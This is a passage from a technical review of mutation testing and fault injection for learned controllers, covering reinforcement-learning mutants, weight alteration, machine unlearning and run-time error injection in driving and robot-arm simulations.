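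Changing the environment's parameters is the surest way to keep a situation out of training, but it can remove other situations too. If no simulated car can change lanes, the agent never sees one cut in, but it also never sees one leave the lane ahead.

Deletion can be more selective when an algorithm stores its experience. Deep Q-networks (DQN), for example, keep past steps in a replay buffer and train repeatedly on samples from it. A filter could discard every step that belongs to a cut-in, but the agent would still drive through cut-ins, and the buffer would keep the recovery that follows. If a team's simulator produced no cut-ins, the agent would never encounter one or record a recovery from it. Filtering the buffer therefore imitates a fault in data storage better than a forgotten situation.

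Reducing exploration narrows the agent's experience without targeting any one situation, and it can prevent the agent from learning the task at all. This makes it a poor way to study a specific gap.

Tambon and colleagues left out the operators that lose stored experiences or change exploration because they had found no reports of real faults like these, and because the exploration operators suit only some algorithms. Requiring reports of real faults makes sense for imitating programming mistakes, but it also excludes the operators closest to a training gap. A team is unlikely to report a missing situation, such as a cut-in, as a bug if it never thought of that situation.

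### What RLMutation injects

RLMutation has 11 operators in three categories. Environment-level operators corrupt what the agent receives, for instance by adding noise to the reward or repeating the previous observation. Agent-level operators imitate coding mistakes, such as a wrong formula for the training loss. Policy-level operators change the network's activation function or the optimiser that adjusts its weights.

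The agent-level operator "missing terminal state" comes closest to removing a situation. It omits the last state of every episode, where the agent reaches its goal or fails, but does not withhold a particular class of operating conditions.

Tambon and colleagues tested the operators on two standard tasks: CartPole, in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and LunarLander, in which it lands a spacecraft between two flags. They used DQN and two algorithms without a replay buffer, A2C and PPO. For every combination of task, algorithm and mutant, they trained 20 agents with different seeds. They applied the environment-level operators at every step, because at lower rates the result might have depended on which steps the operators happened to change.

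They then compared three definitions of killing a mutant:

- The ratio definition pairs each mutated agent with a healthy one. It requires the mutated agent to earn less than 90% of the healthy agent's average reward in at least 80% of the pairs.
- The reward test compares the rewards of the two groups statistically, as DeepCrime does with accuracy.
- The distance test draws ten agents at a time and measures how far their rewards differ, both among healthy agents and between healthy and mutated ones. It kills the mutant if the second distance is significantly greater.

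Counting two choices of activation function, the study judged 68 combinations in the training environment. The ratio definition killed 43, the reward test 49 and the distance test 57. The figure of 43 is corrected for a bug in the operator that removes the discounting of future rewards, which occurred when it was applied to DQN.

A higher count does not make the distance test better. Repeated draws from the same 20 agents overlap, so a test that treats them as independent will overstate the evidence. Comparing two groups of healthy agents would show how often the test reports a fault where none exists.

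### Tests outside the training environment

Nineteen of the 68 combinations survived the reward test in the agents' training environment. Tests in modified environments killed nine of them.

Tambon and colleagues changed the masses of the cart and pole in CartPole, and the gravity and side-engine power in LunarLander. A change that made every agent fail would not help distinguish mutated agents from healthy ones, so they used a binary search to find the point at which healthy agents' scores began to change. Healthy agents still coped between the original setting and that point, so a drop in the mutated agents' reward there was informative.

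In the training environment, the reward test failed to detect "Missing terminal state" in five of the six combinations of task and algorithm. Tests in modified environments detected it in three of those five, including both CartPole cases, where all three modified versions revealed it. An agent can evidently learn the usual version of a task from incomplete experience and still do worse when conditions change.

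The modified environments did not expose every fault. A mutant of A2C with a different activation function failed in the original CartPole, but two of the three modified versions did not reveal the fault. Lower gravity exposed a PPO mutant in LunarLander, but higher gravity did not. Tests therefore need to vary conditions in more than one direction and include the original environment.

Six mutants, including those with a wrong loss function or no update of the observed state, were killed by the reward test in every environment, so they cannot help rank tests.

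The healthy agents did not train in any of the modified conditions either. The comparison shows that a training defect can make an agent cope less well with conditions new to both groups. Measuring the effect of removing a situation would require training the healthy agents with that situation and the mutated agents without it.

### Higher-order mutants

A higher-order mutant combines several faults. Tambon and colleagues combined two at a time, choosing only faults that some of their test environments killed and others did not. They call a combination subsuming if fewer environments kill it than kill one or both of its faults. Suppose environments 1 and 2 kill one fault, environments 2 and 3 kill another, and only environment 2 kills the two together. The combination is harder to detect than either fault, and it is strongly subsuming because any environment that kills it also kills each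 fault alone.

The reward test yielded 12 combinations, including six that were subsuming, two of them strongly. The distance test yielded 23, including 16 that were subsuming, none of them strongly. These proportions are rough because each setting had at most nine test environments, so a single borderline result can change the classification.

Training gaps can also interact in the opposite way. An agent trained without cut-ins may learn to brake hard from drives in which the car ahead stops suddenly, and an agent trained without sudden stops may learn it from cut-ins. Each gap might be harmless alone, but an agent with both gets no practice at hard braking. The selection rule in RLMutation would miss such a pair because it discards any fault that no test kills when the fault is injected alone. Searching all pairs takes a lot of computation: ten situations give 45 pairs, or 900 training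 runs at 20 runs per pair.

### muPRL and later tools

Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *μPRL: A Mutation Testing Pipeline for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, organised faults found by mining software repositories into a taxonomy, derived mutation operators from it and built them into a tool, muPRL. They tried the tool on tasks with discrete actions, such as pushing a cart left or right, and on tasks with continuous actions, using algorithms that included DQN, PPO, SAC and TQC.

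The study found that muPRL's mutants could distinguish strong generators of test scenarios from weak ones, and that their scores were much more sensitive to test quality than RLMutation's. Fault types new to the taxonomy accounted for much of the improvement. This makes muPRL the better tool for judging tests, but a mutant that separates good tests from bad ones need not resemble a missing situation. An operator limits what an agent experiences only if it affects where the agent goes or which steps it learns from. For example, changing how strongly the agent discounts future rewards mainly changes the value it assigns to situations it has already met, although the altered policy may then lead it elsewhere.

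Few tools have followed. When He and colleagues reviewed mutation testing of reinforcement-learning agents in 2026, they named only muPRL, RLMutation and the work of Lu, Sun and Sun. Other recent work under similar names concerns agents built on language models. *AgentAssay* (2026) mutates these agents' prompts, tools and context, and *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows* (2026) mutates how several of them coordinate, but neither changes what a controller experiences in training.

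### When the seed matters as much as the fault

Agents trained in the same way can vary so much that the variation hides the effect of an injected fault. In RLMutation's experiments, the 20 healthy DQN agents in LunarLander averaged 155 points with a standard deviation of 84. With two groups of 20 and that much spread, a difference must be at least about 76 points, nearly half the average score, for a standard comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The healthy PPO agents averaged 262 points with a standard deviation of 16, so a drop of about 15 points would be enough. A mutant may therefore survive because the fault is harmless or because the algorithm's results vary too much to reveal its effect.

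Gou and Lu (2026), in *Detecting Silent Faults at the Environment–Trainer Boundary in Reinforcement Learning*, corrupted observations, actions, rewards and episode endings as they passed between the simulator and the training program. Each fault affected a single value, a percentage of the values or all of them. They trained PPO agents on four simulated tasks, with three seeds per fault, and compared the results with those from ten fault-free seeds. The table shows how much changing one value altered the final reward total, alongside the ordinary spread between seeds.

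| Task | Median change from one altered value | Standard deviation between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 15 | 11 |
| HalfCheetah | 85 | 146 |
| Hopper | 197 | 259 |
| Pusher (robot arm) | 0.7 | 1.9 |

They flagged a run if its final reward was more than three standard deviations from the fault-free average. This check caught at most 21% of the faulty runs on any task, except when a fault affected every value. Using the same seed for the healthy and faulty agents did not isolate the fault's effect on behaviour. On Pendulum and HalfCheetah, all 504 runs with a fault at this boundary ended with different weights from their fault-free counterparts, but a controller with different weights does not necessarily perform worse.

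Gou and Lu conclude that most of these faults changed the run rather than the quality of the policy. Of the 728 faulty runs that passed both of their checks on the learning curve, 723 scored no more than three standard deviations below the fault-free agents when tested again without the fault. But that test used the original tasks, and RLMutation's results suggest that modified tasks might have revealed more. With three seeds per fault, the test was also unlikely to detect a small drop in score.

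Gou and Lu found the faults easily by another method. They recorded every step at both the environment and the training program, then compared the two records. This caught all 585 faulty runs in which they used it and added a median of 3% to training time on Pendulum. The comparison cannot detect a missing situation, such as a car cutting in, because the two records would still match. Counting each situation at the environment would detect it, and would also show how many cut-ins had returned after the experimenter tried to remove them.

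## Altering the trained network directly

Retraining 20 controllers for every fault is slow, and it is impossible without the training data. Post-training injection avoids both problems by changing the weights or structure of the trained network. A car maker that buys a steering network from a supplier can alter some of the weights in a copy and test it in a simulator the same afternoon.

Altering a trained network is much faster than retraining it. *TensorMutation* cites a comparison on a small digit classifier in which mutation analysis took less than 49 minutes with DeepMutation++, a post-training tool, and more than 123 hours with DeepCrime, which retrains the network. *MUFF* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2025) timed both tools on a network that predicts steering angles from camera images. DeepMutation++ took 44 seconds per mutant and DeepCrime about 11 hours.

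Post-training injection also removes variation between training runs from the comparison. The altered copy and the original come from the same run, so any difference between their outputs on the same input must come from the alteration. This matters most in reinforcement learning, where agents without faults can differ so much from one another that the variation hides a fault's effect. Ma and colleagues add that testers of ordinary software already mutate compiled code to avoid recompiling it, and that direct changes to a network can create finer-grained faults than changes to its training.

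The difficulty is knowing which change to the weights corresponds to a missing situation.

### AVFI and its "machine learning faults"

In *AVFI* (2018), Jha, Banerjee and colleagues set out to test a whole simulated vehicle with their Autonomous Vehicle Fault Injector, where earlier work had tested components such as the perception network. They used CARLA, an open driving simulator with streets, traffic, pedestrians and weather. The tests were closed-loop, with a server program that generates the town and sends sensor readings to a client program, which returns driving commands. The client was a convolutional network, a type suited to images, that had learned by imitation to drive using pictures from a camera on the car's bonnet.

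AVFI first selects a location, such as particular neurons or layers, and then injects a fault there from one of four classes.

| Class | What AVFI changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Sensor readings or measurements of the world | Water drops on the camera image |
| Hardware | Bits in processors, sensors or communication networks | A corrupted steering command |
| Timing | The flow of data between components | A command that arrives two seconds late |
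| Machine learning | The network's parameters | Noise added to the weights |

It reports four measures:

- Mission success rate is the percentage of drives in which the car completes its route within a fixed time.
- Traffic violations per kilometre include leaving the lane, driving on the kerb and collisions.
- Accidents per kilometre count collisions only.
- Time to traffic violation runs from the injection of a fault to the violation it causes. A longer time gives the system more opportunity to detect and correct its state.

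These measures need some adjustment for training gaps. A gap is present before the drive begins, so the time to a violation should run from when another car starts to cut in. Violations per kilometre depend on how many cut-ins the route contains, so violations per cut-in would be easier to interpret.

The published results cover sensor and timing faults. Jha and colleagues tested five image faults, which were two kinds of noise, solid and transparent obstructions, and water drops. Success rates fell overall, and both success rates and violations per kilometre varied more between test scenarios. Delaying the network's commands by up to 30 frames, or two seconds, significantly increased violations.

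They published no results for the machine-learning class, and their description of it is ambiguous. They first mention errors that arise "during training or at runtime", which could include a training gap, but the noise they add to the weights is "modeled on real-world hardware failures". Despite its name, the class is therefore closer to a bit flip than to a missing training situation.

*Kayotee* (Jha, Tsai and colleagues, 2019), a later tool from the same group, doesn't fill this gap. It injects faults into the software and hardware of driving systems. According to the survey *Machine Learning Testing* (2019), it improves on AVFI by tracking how errors spread or disappear in a closed-loop simulation and by flipping bits directly in the state of processors and graphics chips. Jha and his colleagues used it on a proprietary Nvidia driving system and examined effects on hardware, software,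 vehicle dynamics and traffic. Their abstract mentions neither training data nor missing situations.

### The Learning by Cheating experiments

AVFI's published results include no drives with a damaged network. Piazzesi, Hong and Ceccarelli (2022) reported such drives four years later, in *Attacks and Faults Injection in Self-Driving Agents on the Carla Simulator*. They used Learning by Cheating, a driving agent from 2019. It receives a camera image, the car's speed and an instruction such as "turn left", and predicts waypoints, the places the car should pass through next. A simple controller then converts the waypoints into steering, throttle and braking.

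The researchers used PyTorchFI, a tool that overwrites values inside a network while it runs. At every simulation step, they replaced either a weight or a neuron's output with a random value from a chosen range. The table gives totals over five drives on each of four routes.

| What they overwrote | Range of values | Drives completed, of 20 | Drives with a collision, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron | −1,000 to 1,000 | 4 | 16 |
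| One neuron | −10,000 to 10,000 | 0 | 20 |
| One neuron in each convolutional layer | −50 to 50 | 5 | 14 |
| One neuron in each convolutional layer | −100 to 100 | 0 | 20 |
| One weight | −1,000 to 1,000 | 16 | 3 |
| One weight | −10,000 to 10,000 | 16 | 4 |

Without faults, the agent completed 96 of 120 drives, the same 80% as with one altered weight. The comparison is approximate because the fault-free routes have different labels from the routes in the table. Piazzesi and colleagues attribute the weak effect to the network having an immense number of weights and not using all of them for every input.

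The inserted values were far outside PyTorchFI's default range of −1 to 1, so they impaired the controller's driving in general. With the largest neuron values, the car crashed on two of the routes before it reached a traffic light. A controller that had never trained on cut-ins would probably have driven those routes normally until another car cut in.

### Why weight noise does damage everywhere

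The simplest way to alter a trained network is to add a random number to some or all of its weights:

$$w' = w + e, \qquad e \sim \mathcal{N}(0, s^2).$$

Here $w$ is the original weight and $e$ is drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $s$. About 99.7% of the altered weights stay within $3s$ of their original values.

A controller with two weights shows how this differs from a training gap. Let the braking command be $u = a x_1 + b x_2$, where $x_1$ is how fast the gap to the car ahead is closing and $x_2$ is how fast a car from the next lane is moving sideways into that gap. When no car is cutting in, $x_2$ is zero. Suppose training on all the data gives $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0.8$. If the data contain no cut-ins, training never changes $b$, so it keeps its starting value, here zero.

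| Version | $a$ | $b$ | Braking in ordinary following ($x_1=2$, $x_2=0$) | Braking in a cut-in ($x_1=2$, $x_2=1$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on everything | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Trained without cut-ins | 0.5 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Noise added afterwards | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.9 |

The training gap makes the controller brake far too weakly in a cut-in but does not affect ordinary following, whereas the noise makes it brake slightly wrongly in both. To imitate the gap, the noise would have to lower $b$ by 0.8 without changing $a$. With $s = 0.1$, that change to $b$ is eight standard deviations. A larger $s$ makes it more likely, but also disturbs $a$ more.

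The same holds for larger networks. If $\ell_S(\theta)$ is again the average discrepancy in situation $S$, adding small independent noise to every weight changes it on average by

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell_S(\theta + e)] - \ell_S(\theta) \approx \frac{s^2}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}(H_S),$$

where $H_S$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $\ell_S$ and $\mathrm{tr}$ adds up its diagonal. Upward and downward changes cancel to a first approximation, and what remains depends on how sharply the discrepancy curves upwards around the trained weights. Noise therefore tends to harm every situation that the network has learned to handle precisely. Retraining without cut-ins still minimises the discrepancy in all the other situations, which limits the side effects. It doesn't rule them out, because situations share weights in a real network.

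Results from Ma and colleagues fit this account. When they altered a trained MNIST network, the resulting mutants misclassified some images of all ten digits, but at uneven rates. Averaged over several kinds of alteration, the rates ranged from 1.48% for threes to 10.45% for eights.

### DeepMutation's eight model-level operators

Adding noise is one of eight operators that DeepMutation applies to finished networks. The others rearrange or disable larger parts.

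| Operator | What it changes |
|---|---|
| Gaussian fuzzing | Adds random noise to weights |
| Weight shuffling | Rearranges the weights on a neuron's incoming connections |
| Neuron effect blocking | Sets a neuron's outgoing weights to zero |
| Neuron activation inverse | Reverses the sign of a neuron's value before its activation function |
| Neuron switch | Exchanges two neurons in the same layer |
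| Layer deactivation | Cancels what a whole layer does |
| Layer addition | Inserts a new layer or a copy of an existing one |
| Activation function removal | Removes the activation functions of a layer, which make its response non-linear |

Ma and colleagues altered a randomly chosen 1% of the weights or neurons, the same percentage they used for changes to the training data. On 1,000 balanced test images, mutants of the smaller MNIST network misclassified an average of 4.38% after direct alteration and 0.23% after faulty training. Mutants of the CIFAR-10 network misclassified more after faulty training (17.20%) than after direct alteration (11.48%). Altering a given percentage of weights is therefore not a substitute for removing the same percentage of training data.

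None of the eight operators targets a particular situation, such as a cut-in. Neuron effect blocking could come closest if an experimenter first recorded which neurons are active mainly during cut-ins and then blocked them. But this would remove the learned response without replacing it, whereas a network trained without cut-ins would have used the same neurons for something else.

### Making the mutants stable with MuFF

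Random alterations also give erratic results. Kim and his co-authors applied neuron activation inverse twice to one trained MNIST network, and the two mutants differed in accuracy by 44 percentage points. On the steering network, the average score for most kinds of DeepMutation++ mutant was still unstable after 100 copies. This is partly because of how DeepMutation++ adds noise. It multiplies a weight by $1 + e$, which reverses the weight's sign whenever $e$ falls below −1, and then clips the result to between −1 and 1.

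Their tool, MuFF, only weakens weights:

$$w' = (1-\lambda)\,w, \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1.$$

The weight inhibitor applies this to randomly selected weights anywhere in the network, 5% of them by default. The neuron inhibitor selects neurons and weakens their outgoing weights. MuFF then searches for the smallest $\lambda$ that has a detectable effect. It starts in the middle of the range, makes mutants from 20 trained originals, and adds more until the standard error of their average score is below 5% of that average. It tries a smaller $\lambda$ if the mutants are significantly worse than the originals or if the average never settles, and a larger one otherwise.

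Only good tests can kill the resulting mutant. Kim and colleagues measured this as sensitivity, the share of the mutation score lost when a weaker set of tests replaces the full one. On the steering network, sensitivity was 77.5% for the weight inhibitor and 100% for the neuron inhibitor, compared with an average of 50% for DeepCrime's operators. On the same network, MuFF was 55 times faster than DeepCrime but about 16 times slower than DeepMutation++.

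This makes MuFF useful for comparing tests of a controller, but not for estimating how much harm a training gap would do. The search sets the severity at the limit of what the tests can detect, while a real gap may be harmless or catastrophic. Kim and colleagues also compared patterns of neuron activity and found that MuFF's mutants resembled one another more than they resembled DeepCrime's, so weakening weights evidently produces a different kind of network than retraining with a fault does. Kim and colleagues tested the steering network only on recorded images, so we don't know how its mutants would behave on the road.

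### Learning what a training fault does to the weights

*TensorMutation* describes a tool that learns alterations from examples of retraining, instead of having people design them by hand. The tool's developers trained networks normally and again with a DeepCrime fault, using the same random seeds so that each neuron in one version had a counterpart in the other. They subtracted the original weights from the faulty ones to find the change that the fault had caused. They collected 25,252 such pairs from 71 small classifiers.

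They then trained a graph neural network, which operates on nodes and the links between them, to predict these changes. Its input is the original classifier, represented as a graph with neurons as nodes and weights on the links, and a description of the fault, such as a lower learning rate. They trained it to reproduce both the faulty classifier's behaviour and the direction in which the weights moved. For a new classifier, the tool adds the predicted changes to the existing weights without retraining.

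The tool cannot imitate a missing situation because it leaves out DeepCrime's data operators. Extending it to do so would take more than another set of pairs. "Lower the learning rate to 0.001" describes a fault completely, but the predictor has no information about what cut-ins look like, so to apply "remove the cut-ins" it would probably need examples of them or a record of how the network responds to them. There is some reason to try this, since data faults left systematic differences in the trained weights in work by Shah, Rahman and Khomh that *TensorMutation* cites.

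The predictor gives only rough estimates for the faults it does cover. On nine classifiers that it had not trained on, the median cosine similarity between predicted and actual weight changes was 0.227, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The error was 1.030 times the size of the actual change, slightly worse than the score of 1 for predicting no change.

The predicted and retrained mutants matched somewhat better in behaviour. The median overlap between the test inputs they got wrong was 0.232 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.126 for random changes of the same size. But the predictions beat the random changes on only five of the nine classifiers, so the advantage could be chance. Random changes of matching size are a good control for any post-training method, because they show how much of the resemblance comes from damaging the network by about the right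 amount.

### Erasing one situation by machine unlearning

Machine unlearning is the only one of these methods that starts from chosen training examples. It removes their influence from a trained model, usually because someone has asked for their data to be deleted. *Machine Unlearning* (2024), a survey, distinguishes exact unlearning, which speeds up retraining on the remaining data, from approximate unlearning, which changes the parameters directly. *MUBox* (2025) defines the goal of approximate unlearning as a model nearly indistinguishable from one retrained without the deleted data.

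To inject a training gap, an experimenter could in principle make the finished controller unlearn the 500 cut-in episodes, which would give roughly the network that retraining on the other 9,500 episodes would have produced. This would be more selective than adding noise to the weights, but it requires at least the cut-in episodes, so it doesn't help a buyer who has only the network.

No published study appears to have used unlearning to inject faults. The closest work linking unlearning with software testing is *Towards Reliable Testing of Machine Unlearning* (Mazhar and Galhotra, 2026), which instead tests whether unlearning has worked.

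Checking whether the controller now does badly on the erased examples can mislead. Wu, Kambimbi and colleagues (2026), in *Do Influence-Derived Data Perturbations Enable Machine Unlearning?*, point out that lower accuracy on erased data can mean the network is further from what retraining without that data would produce. Suppose a classifier gets 100% of its training images right and 93% of new images. If someone deletes 500 training images at random and retrains the classifier without them, it should get about 93% of those 500 right, because they are now new to it. An unlearning method that lowers accuracy on the deleted images to 40% has damaged the classifier more than deleting them and retraining would have.

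Their proof assumes random deletion. Cut-ins are not a random sample of driving, so a controller retrained without them may do much worse on them than on other traffic. The standard of comparison stays the same, however. Wu and his co-authors add up the differences between the unlearned and the retrained model over several measures $M_k$, with weights $w_k$:

$$\mathrm{Diff} = \sum_k w_k\,\bigl|M_k(\theta_{\text{unlearn}}) - M_k(\theta_{\text{retrain}})\bigr|.$$

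In the invented cut-in experiment, the controller retrained without cut-ins had collision rates of 14% in cut-in tests and 1% in other tests. With both weights set to 1, an unlearned controller with rates of 12% and 1.2% would differ from the retrained one by 2.2 points. An unlearned controller with rates of 60% and 3% would differ by 48 points, even though it has "forgotten" cut-ins more thoroughly.

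Unlearning can change a network too little or too much, as the two-weight controller shows. Further training on ordinary following leaves $b$ at 0.8, because $x_2$ is always zero there, so the controller still handles cut-ins correctly. Training it to make larger errors on cut-ins could push $b$ down to −1. With $a$ unchanged, it would then not brake at all in the cut-in from the table, whereas the controller retrained from scratch brakes at 1.0. It would have learned a wrong response, so the fault is more like mislabelled data than a gap in the data.

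More principled methods estimate where retraining would move the weights. If $\rho$ is the share of the data to delete, $L_F$ the average error on the deleted data and $H_R$ the matrix of second derivatives of the error on the remaining data, Wu and colleagues derive

$$\theta_{\text{retrain}} - \theta_{\text{orig}} \approx \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\,H_R^{-1}\,\nabla L_F(\theta_{\text{orig}}).$$

The inverse matrix favours movements that barely worsen performance in the remaining situations, which random noise cannot do. But the formula holds only for small movements, and only if the remaining data determine every relevant weight. In the two-weight example, they do not constrain $b$, so $H_R$ has no inverse. The approximation therefore fails for a situation whose inputs occur nowhere else in training, which is the most important case here.

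Practical results are also mixed. Wu and colleagues tested a method that alters training images so that a short round of further training imitates this movement. On CIFAR-10, it failed their test for direct deletion with all three seeds, and its results were further from those of retraining than the results of two established unlearning methods were. The experiments deleted random images, so they don't show how well any of the methods would erase a whole situation.

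An experimenter could test whether unlearning gives similar results to retraining by retraining a controller without a few situations, unlearning the same situations from a controller trained on all the data, and comparing the two in closed-loop tests. If they differed by no more than retrained controllers differ among themselves, unlearning might be good enough to screen the remaining situations. The experimenter would have to compare each kind of cut-in separately, since Mazhar and Galhotra show that standard checks can miss influence that survives in subgroups or through related features. Some of that influence should survive, since the episodes of hard braking stay in the data.

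## Leaving the network unchanged and injecting faults around it

In run-time injection, the tester leaves the finished network unchanged and alters what it receives, what it outputs or what happens around it. AVFI, for example, added water drops to the camera image. The tested network is therefore the same one that a car maker will put on the road, whereas retraining a controller without cut-ins or altering its weights produces a different network.

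Passengers' safety also depends on the whole car, not just the network. If the controller brakes too weakly when another car cuts in, an emergency braking system with its own radar may still prevent a collision. A test of the network alone would count this as a failure, and it would miss a small error that no safeguard catches. Testing the complete system distinguishes these cases and requires neither the training data nor weeks of retraining.

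### Presenting the situation or imitating the error

Testers do this in two ways. One is to put the deployed controller in a situation it never trained on, for example by staging cut-ins in a simulator. If the network has a fault, the cut-in activates it. The tester doesn't have to guess how the network will go wrong, and it may not go wrong at all if it generalises well. But the tester has to know that the training data contained no cut-ins, and a company that bought the network may have no way to find out.

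A tester can instead replace a component's output with the error that a training gap would produce. Many driving systems have a perception network that passes a list of detected objects to a planning program. Deleting from this list a car that cuts in imitates a perception network that never learned to recognise such a car. The tester can produce the error at will, but has to assume that a network with that training gap would make it.

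The two techniques measure different quantities. Let $S$ be a cut-in, $E$ the event that the network misses the car, $\bar{E}$ the event that it detects the car, and $C$ a collision. Then

$$P(C \mid S) = P(E \mid S)\,P(C \mid E, S) + P(\bar{E} \mid S)\,P(C \mid \bar{E}, S).$$

Suppose the network misses 10% of cut-ins, and a collision follows 30% of the missed cut-ins and 1% of the others. The overall collision rate is then 3.9%, and testers can estimate it directly by staging cut-ins for the real network. If they instead delete the car from the list every time, they estimate only the 30%. This takes far fewer drives, because 100 injected errors give as much information about missed cars as 1,000 ordinary cut-ins. But it doesn't measure how often the network would miss a car, which is the part that depends on training.

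Some controllers use a single network to turn camera images directly into steering, so they have no list of objects for the tester to falsify. The tester can then replace only the final command, for instance with weaker braking.

### Hallucinations at a simulated crossing

In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026) falsified the list of detected cars in a simulation. The automated car has to cross a one-way street without traffic lights while five cars with right of way approach at up to 54 km/h. Its control program predicts when the crossing will be clear, selects the nearest gap the car can reach within the speed limit, and adjusts the speed to arrive in the middle of that gap.

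The researchers call the injected errors hallucinations. The last column of the table is a judgement about which of them could result from a gap in a perception network's training.

| Error | What the injection does | Odds of a collision (baseline = 1) | Plausible result of a training gap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed detection | Removes one car | 5.20 | Yes |
| Blind region | Removes all cars in a strip 40° to 60° wide | 4.92 | Rarely; more often a badly placed sensor |
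| Angular drift | Rotates the cars' positions by 5° to 25° | 2.52 | Rarely; more often poor calibration |
| Phantom | Adds a car that does not exist | 2.23 | Yes |
| Latency | Delays the information by about 0.3 or 0.6 seconds | 1.81 | No |
| Linear drift | Multiplies distances by a random factor between 0 and 2 | 1.46 (not significant) | Possibly |

The study combined 20 settings of these errors with five probabilities between 1% and 50%. An intermittent error appeared at random in individual control cycles, which ran about 70 times a second. For a permanent error, a single random draw at the start decided whether it was present for the whole run. Each of the 200 combinations was run about 50 times. Including the baseline, the study analysed 18,356 valid runs, 8,695 of them without injection.

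Injection roughly tripled the odds of a collision. The baseline odds were about 0.01, so most runs with injection still ended safely. Permanent errors raised the odds to 3.86 times the baseline and intermittent ones to 2.34 times. Errors with a probability of 1% or 5% made no significant difference, but at 50% the odds were 8.53 times the baseline. The figure for permanent errors includes many runs in which the error never occurred, so it understates how dangerous these errors are when they occur. Intermittent errors, by contrast, appeared in almost every run, because even a probability of 1% produces one about every 1.4 seconds.

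The results for distance are harder to accept. Without injection, the car kept an average of at least 8.62 metres from the nearest crossing car, and permanent errors reduced this by 1.73 metres. But a permanent error should have occurred in only about 18% of the runs, averaged over the five probabilities. If the other 82% resembled the baseline, the affected runs would have had to lose an average of 9.5 metres, which is more than the baseline distance itself. Going by the published design, something else must have differed between the baseline and the injection runs. The collision figures look sounder because the odds of a collision stayed near the baseline at low error probabilities and rose as errors became more probable. Nascimento and colleagues recommend that future studies report how often each error actually occurred, which would help to explain the distance results.

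The effect of an error also depended heavily on the layout of the scene. Hiding or inventing the first car in the stream raised the odds of a collision about sixfold, but doing the same with the third car reduced them to about a quarter of the baseline. Rotating positions by 25° to the right raised the odds sevenfold, while no rotation to the left had a significant effect. A ranking of errors from this crossing may therefore not hold at another.

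The study lists poor generalisation by learned models among the causes of missed detections, but its simulation contains no neural network. The control program follows hand-written rules, and the cars' positions come from the simulator with some sensor error added. The study therefore measures how well one rule-based controller performs when given wrong information.

Learned controllers are also more sensitive to injected faults in some situations than in others. In *FaultGene*, Yuan and Kurdahi (2026) report tests of PilotNet, a network that steers from camera images. With 10% of the images missing, it completed 90% of drives along an ordinary lane and 85% of those through a sharp curve. A second system, with a learned planner, completed 94% of drives behind another vehicle but only 55% of overtaking manoeuvres. Missing images are a sensor fault rather than a training gap, but the results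 are a reason to test an injected error in several situations, including difficult ones.

### EAST and the robot arms

In *EAST*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) injected faults around two learned controllers for a two-armed robot without changing the controllers' published weights. Both controllers turn camera images and joint positions into movements, and one, RDT, also takes a written instruction. The six simulated tasks included passing a block from one arm to the other and opening a microwave door.

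The researchers began with failures that others had described. They collected 107 entries from 15 papers and kept 81 that documented a danger rather than just an unfinished task. From these they derived six kinds of unsafe behaviour:

- collisions and unsafe contact
- failure to grasp or hold an object
- bad release or placement
- confusion about the target or about which object plays which role
- actions at the wrong time or in the wrong order
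- acting before the conditions are safe, or failing to recover

A seventh category describes hazardous contexts, such as a harmful instruction, and can apply alongside any of the other six. Eight operators create conditions in which such behaviour might occur. The table shows the results of a first experiment with 200 injections per operator.

| Operator | Runs in which the robot met the intended danger | Runs with a safety violation |
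|---|---|---|
| Hide the target in the camera image | 150 | 85 |
| Remove the target from the instruction | 166 | 67 |
| Swap two roles in the instruction | 166 | 67 |
| Move or turn an object | 116 | 68 |
| Change an object's friction | 166 | 68 |
| Override a gripper command | 103 | 76 |
| Delay one arm | 163 | 68 |
| Mistime the release in a handover | 200 | 200 |

Moving an object or changing its friction may create a situation that is new to the controller. Overriding the gripper or delaying an arm imitates a wrong output from the controller.

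All 1,600 injections took effect, but the robot met the intended danger in only 1,230 runs. In the others, it may, for example, have failed at the task before the danger arose. Arlat and his co-authors described this problem of non-significant experiments in the 1990s. Recording separately whether the robot met the danger prevents a tester from mistaking an untested controller for a robust one.

Seven of the eight operators produced very similar numbers of violations. Removing the target from an instruction and swapping two roles in it gave identical counts for every outcome. The controllers may have committed many of these violations without the injected faults, since such different faults would probably have produced more varied results if they were the main cause. None of the 1,600 control runs, which used an ineffective fault, produced a safety report, but this does not rule out that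 explanation because EAST counts a safety failure only if the robot has met the injected danger. Counting every violation of the same safety rules with and without injection would show how many the faults caused.

Checking only whether the robot finished its task would have missed some dangerous behavior. In a later comparison, 82 of 515 valid EAST runs completed the task despite a violation. In one of these runs, the researchers had changed "place the container on the plate" to "place the plate on the container". The robot first released an object in the wrong place but later passed the test for the original task.

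Tian and colleagues did not establish which injected conditions were absent from the controllers' training. A moved object, for example, may still lie well within the range of positions in the training examples. To trace a violation to a training gap, a tester would have to compare each injected condition with those examples. Ideally, the tester would also retrain the controller with the condition included.

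### Testing the safeguards

A safeguard must detect an error and then prevent it from causing harm. Suppose a car cuts in during each of 100 drives, and a tester deletes it from the list of detected objects. A monitor raises the alarm in 80 drives, and emergency braking prevents a collision in 60 of those. Coverage, the share of faults handled properly, is 60%. A perfect monitor would raise it only to about 75% unless the braking also improved. The tester also needs drives without injected errors to measure false alarms, because a monitor that always raised the alarm would detect every deleted car.

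In their 2021 benchmark, Ferreira and colleagues scored monitors for image classifiers separately on whether they recognised unfamiliar images and on whether they were right to cancel the classifier's answer. Three of the monitors did no better than a random one. A monitor that flags a familiar image the classifier has misread is wrong about the image but prevents an error, while one that flags an unfamiliar image the classifier has read correctly is right that the image is unfamiliar but cancels a good answer. For training gaps, the score for cancelling answers matters more, because a network that generalises well needs no intervention.

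The benchmark is now mainly of historical interest. It covered three monitors, one each for the classifier's inputs, internal values and outputs. It presented single images in random order, so it could not show whether an alarm would have left enough time to brake.

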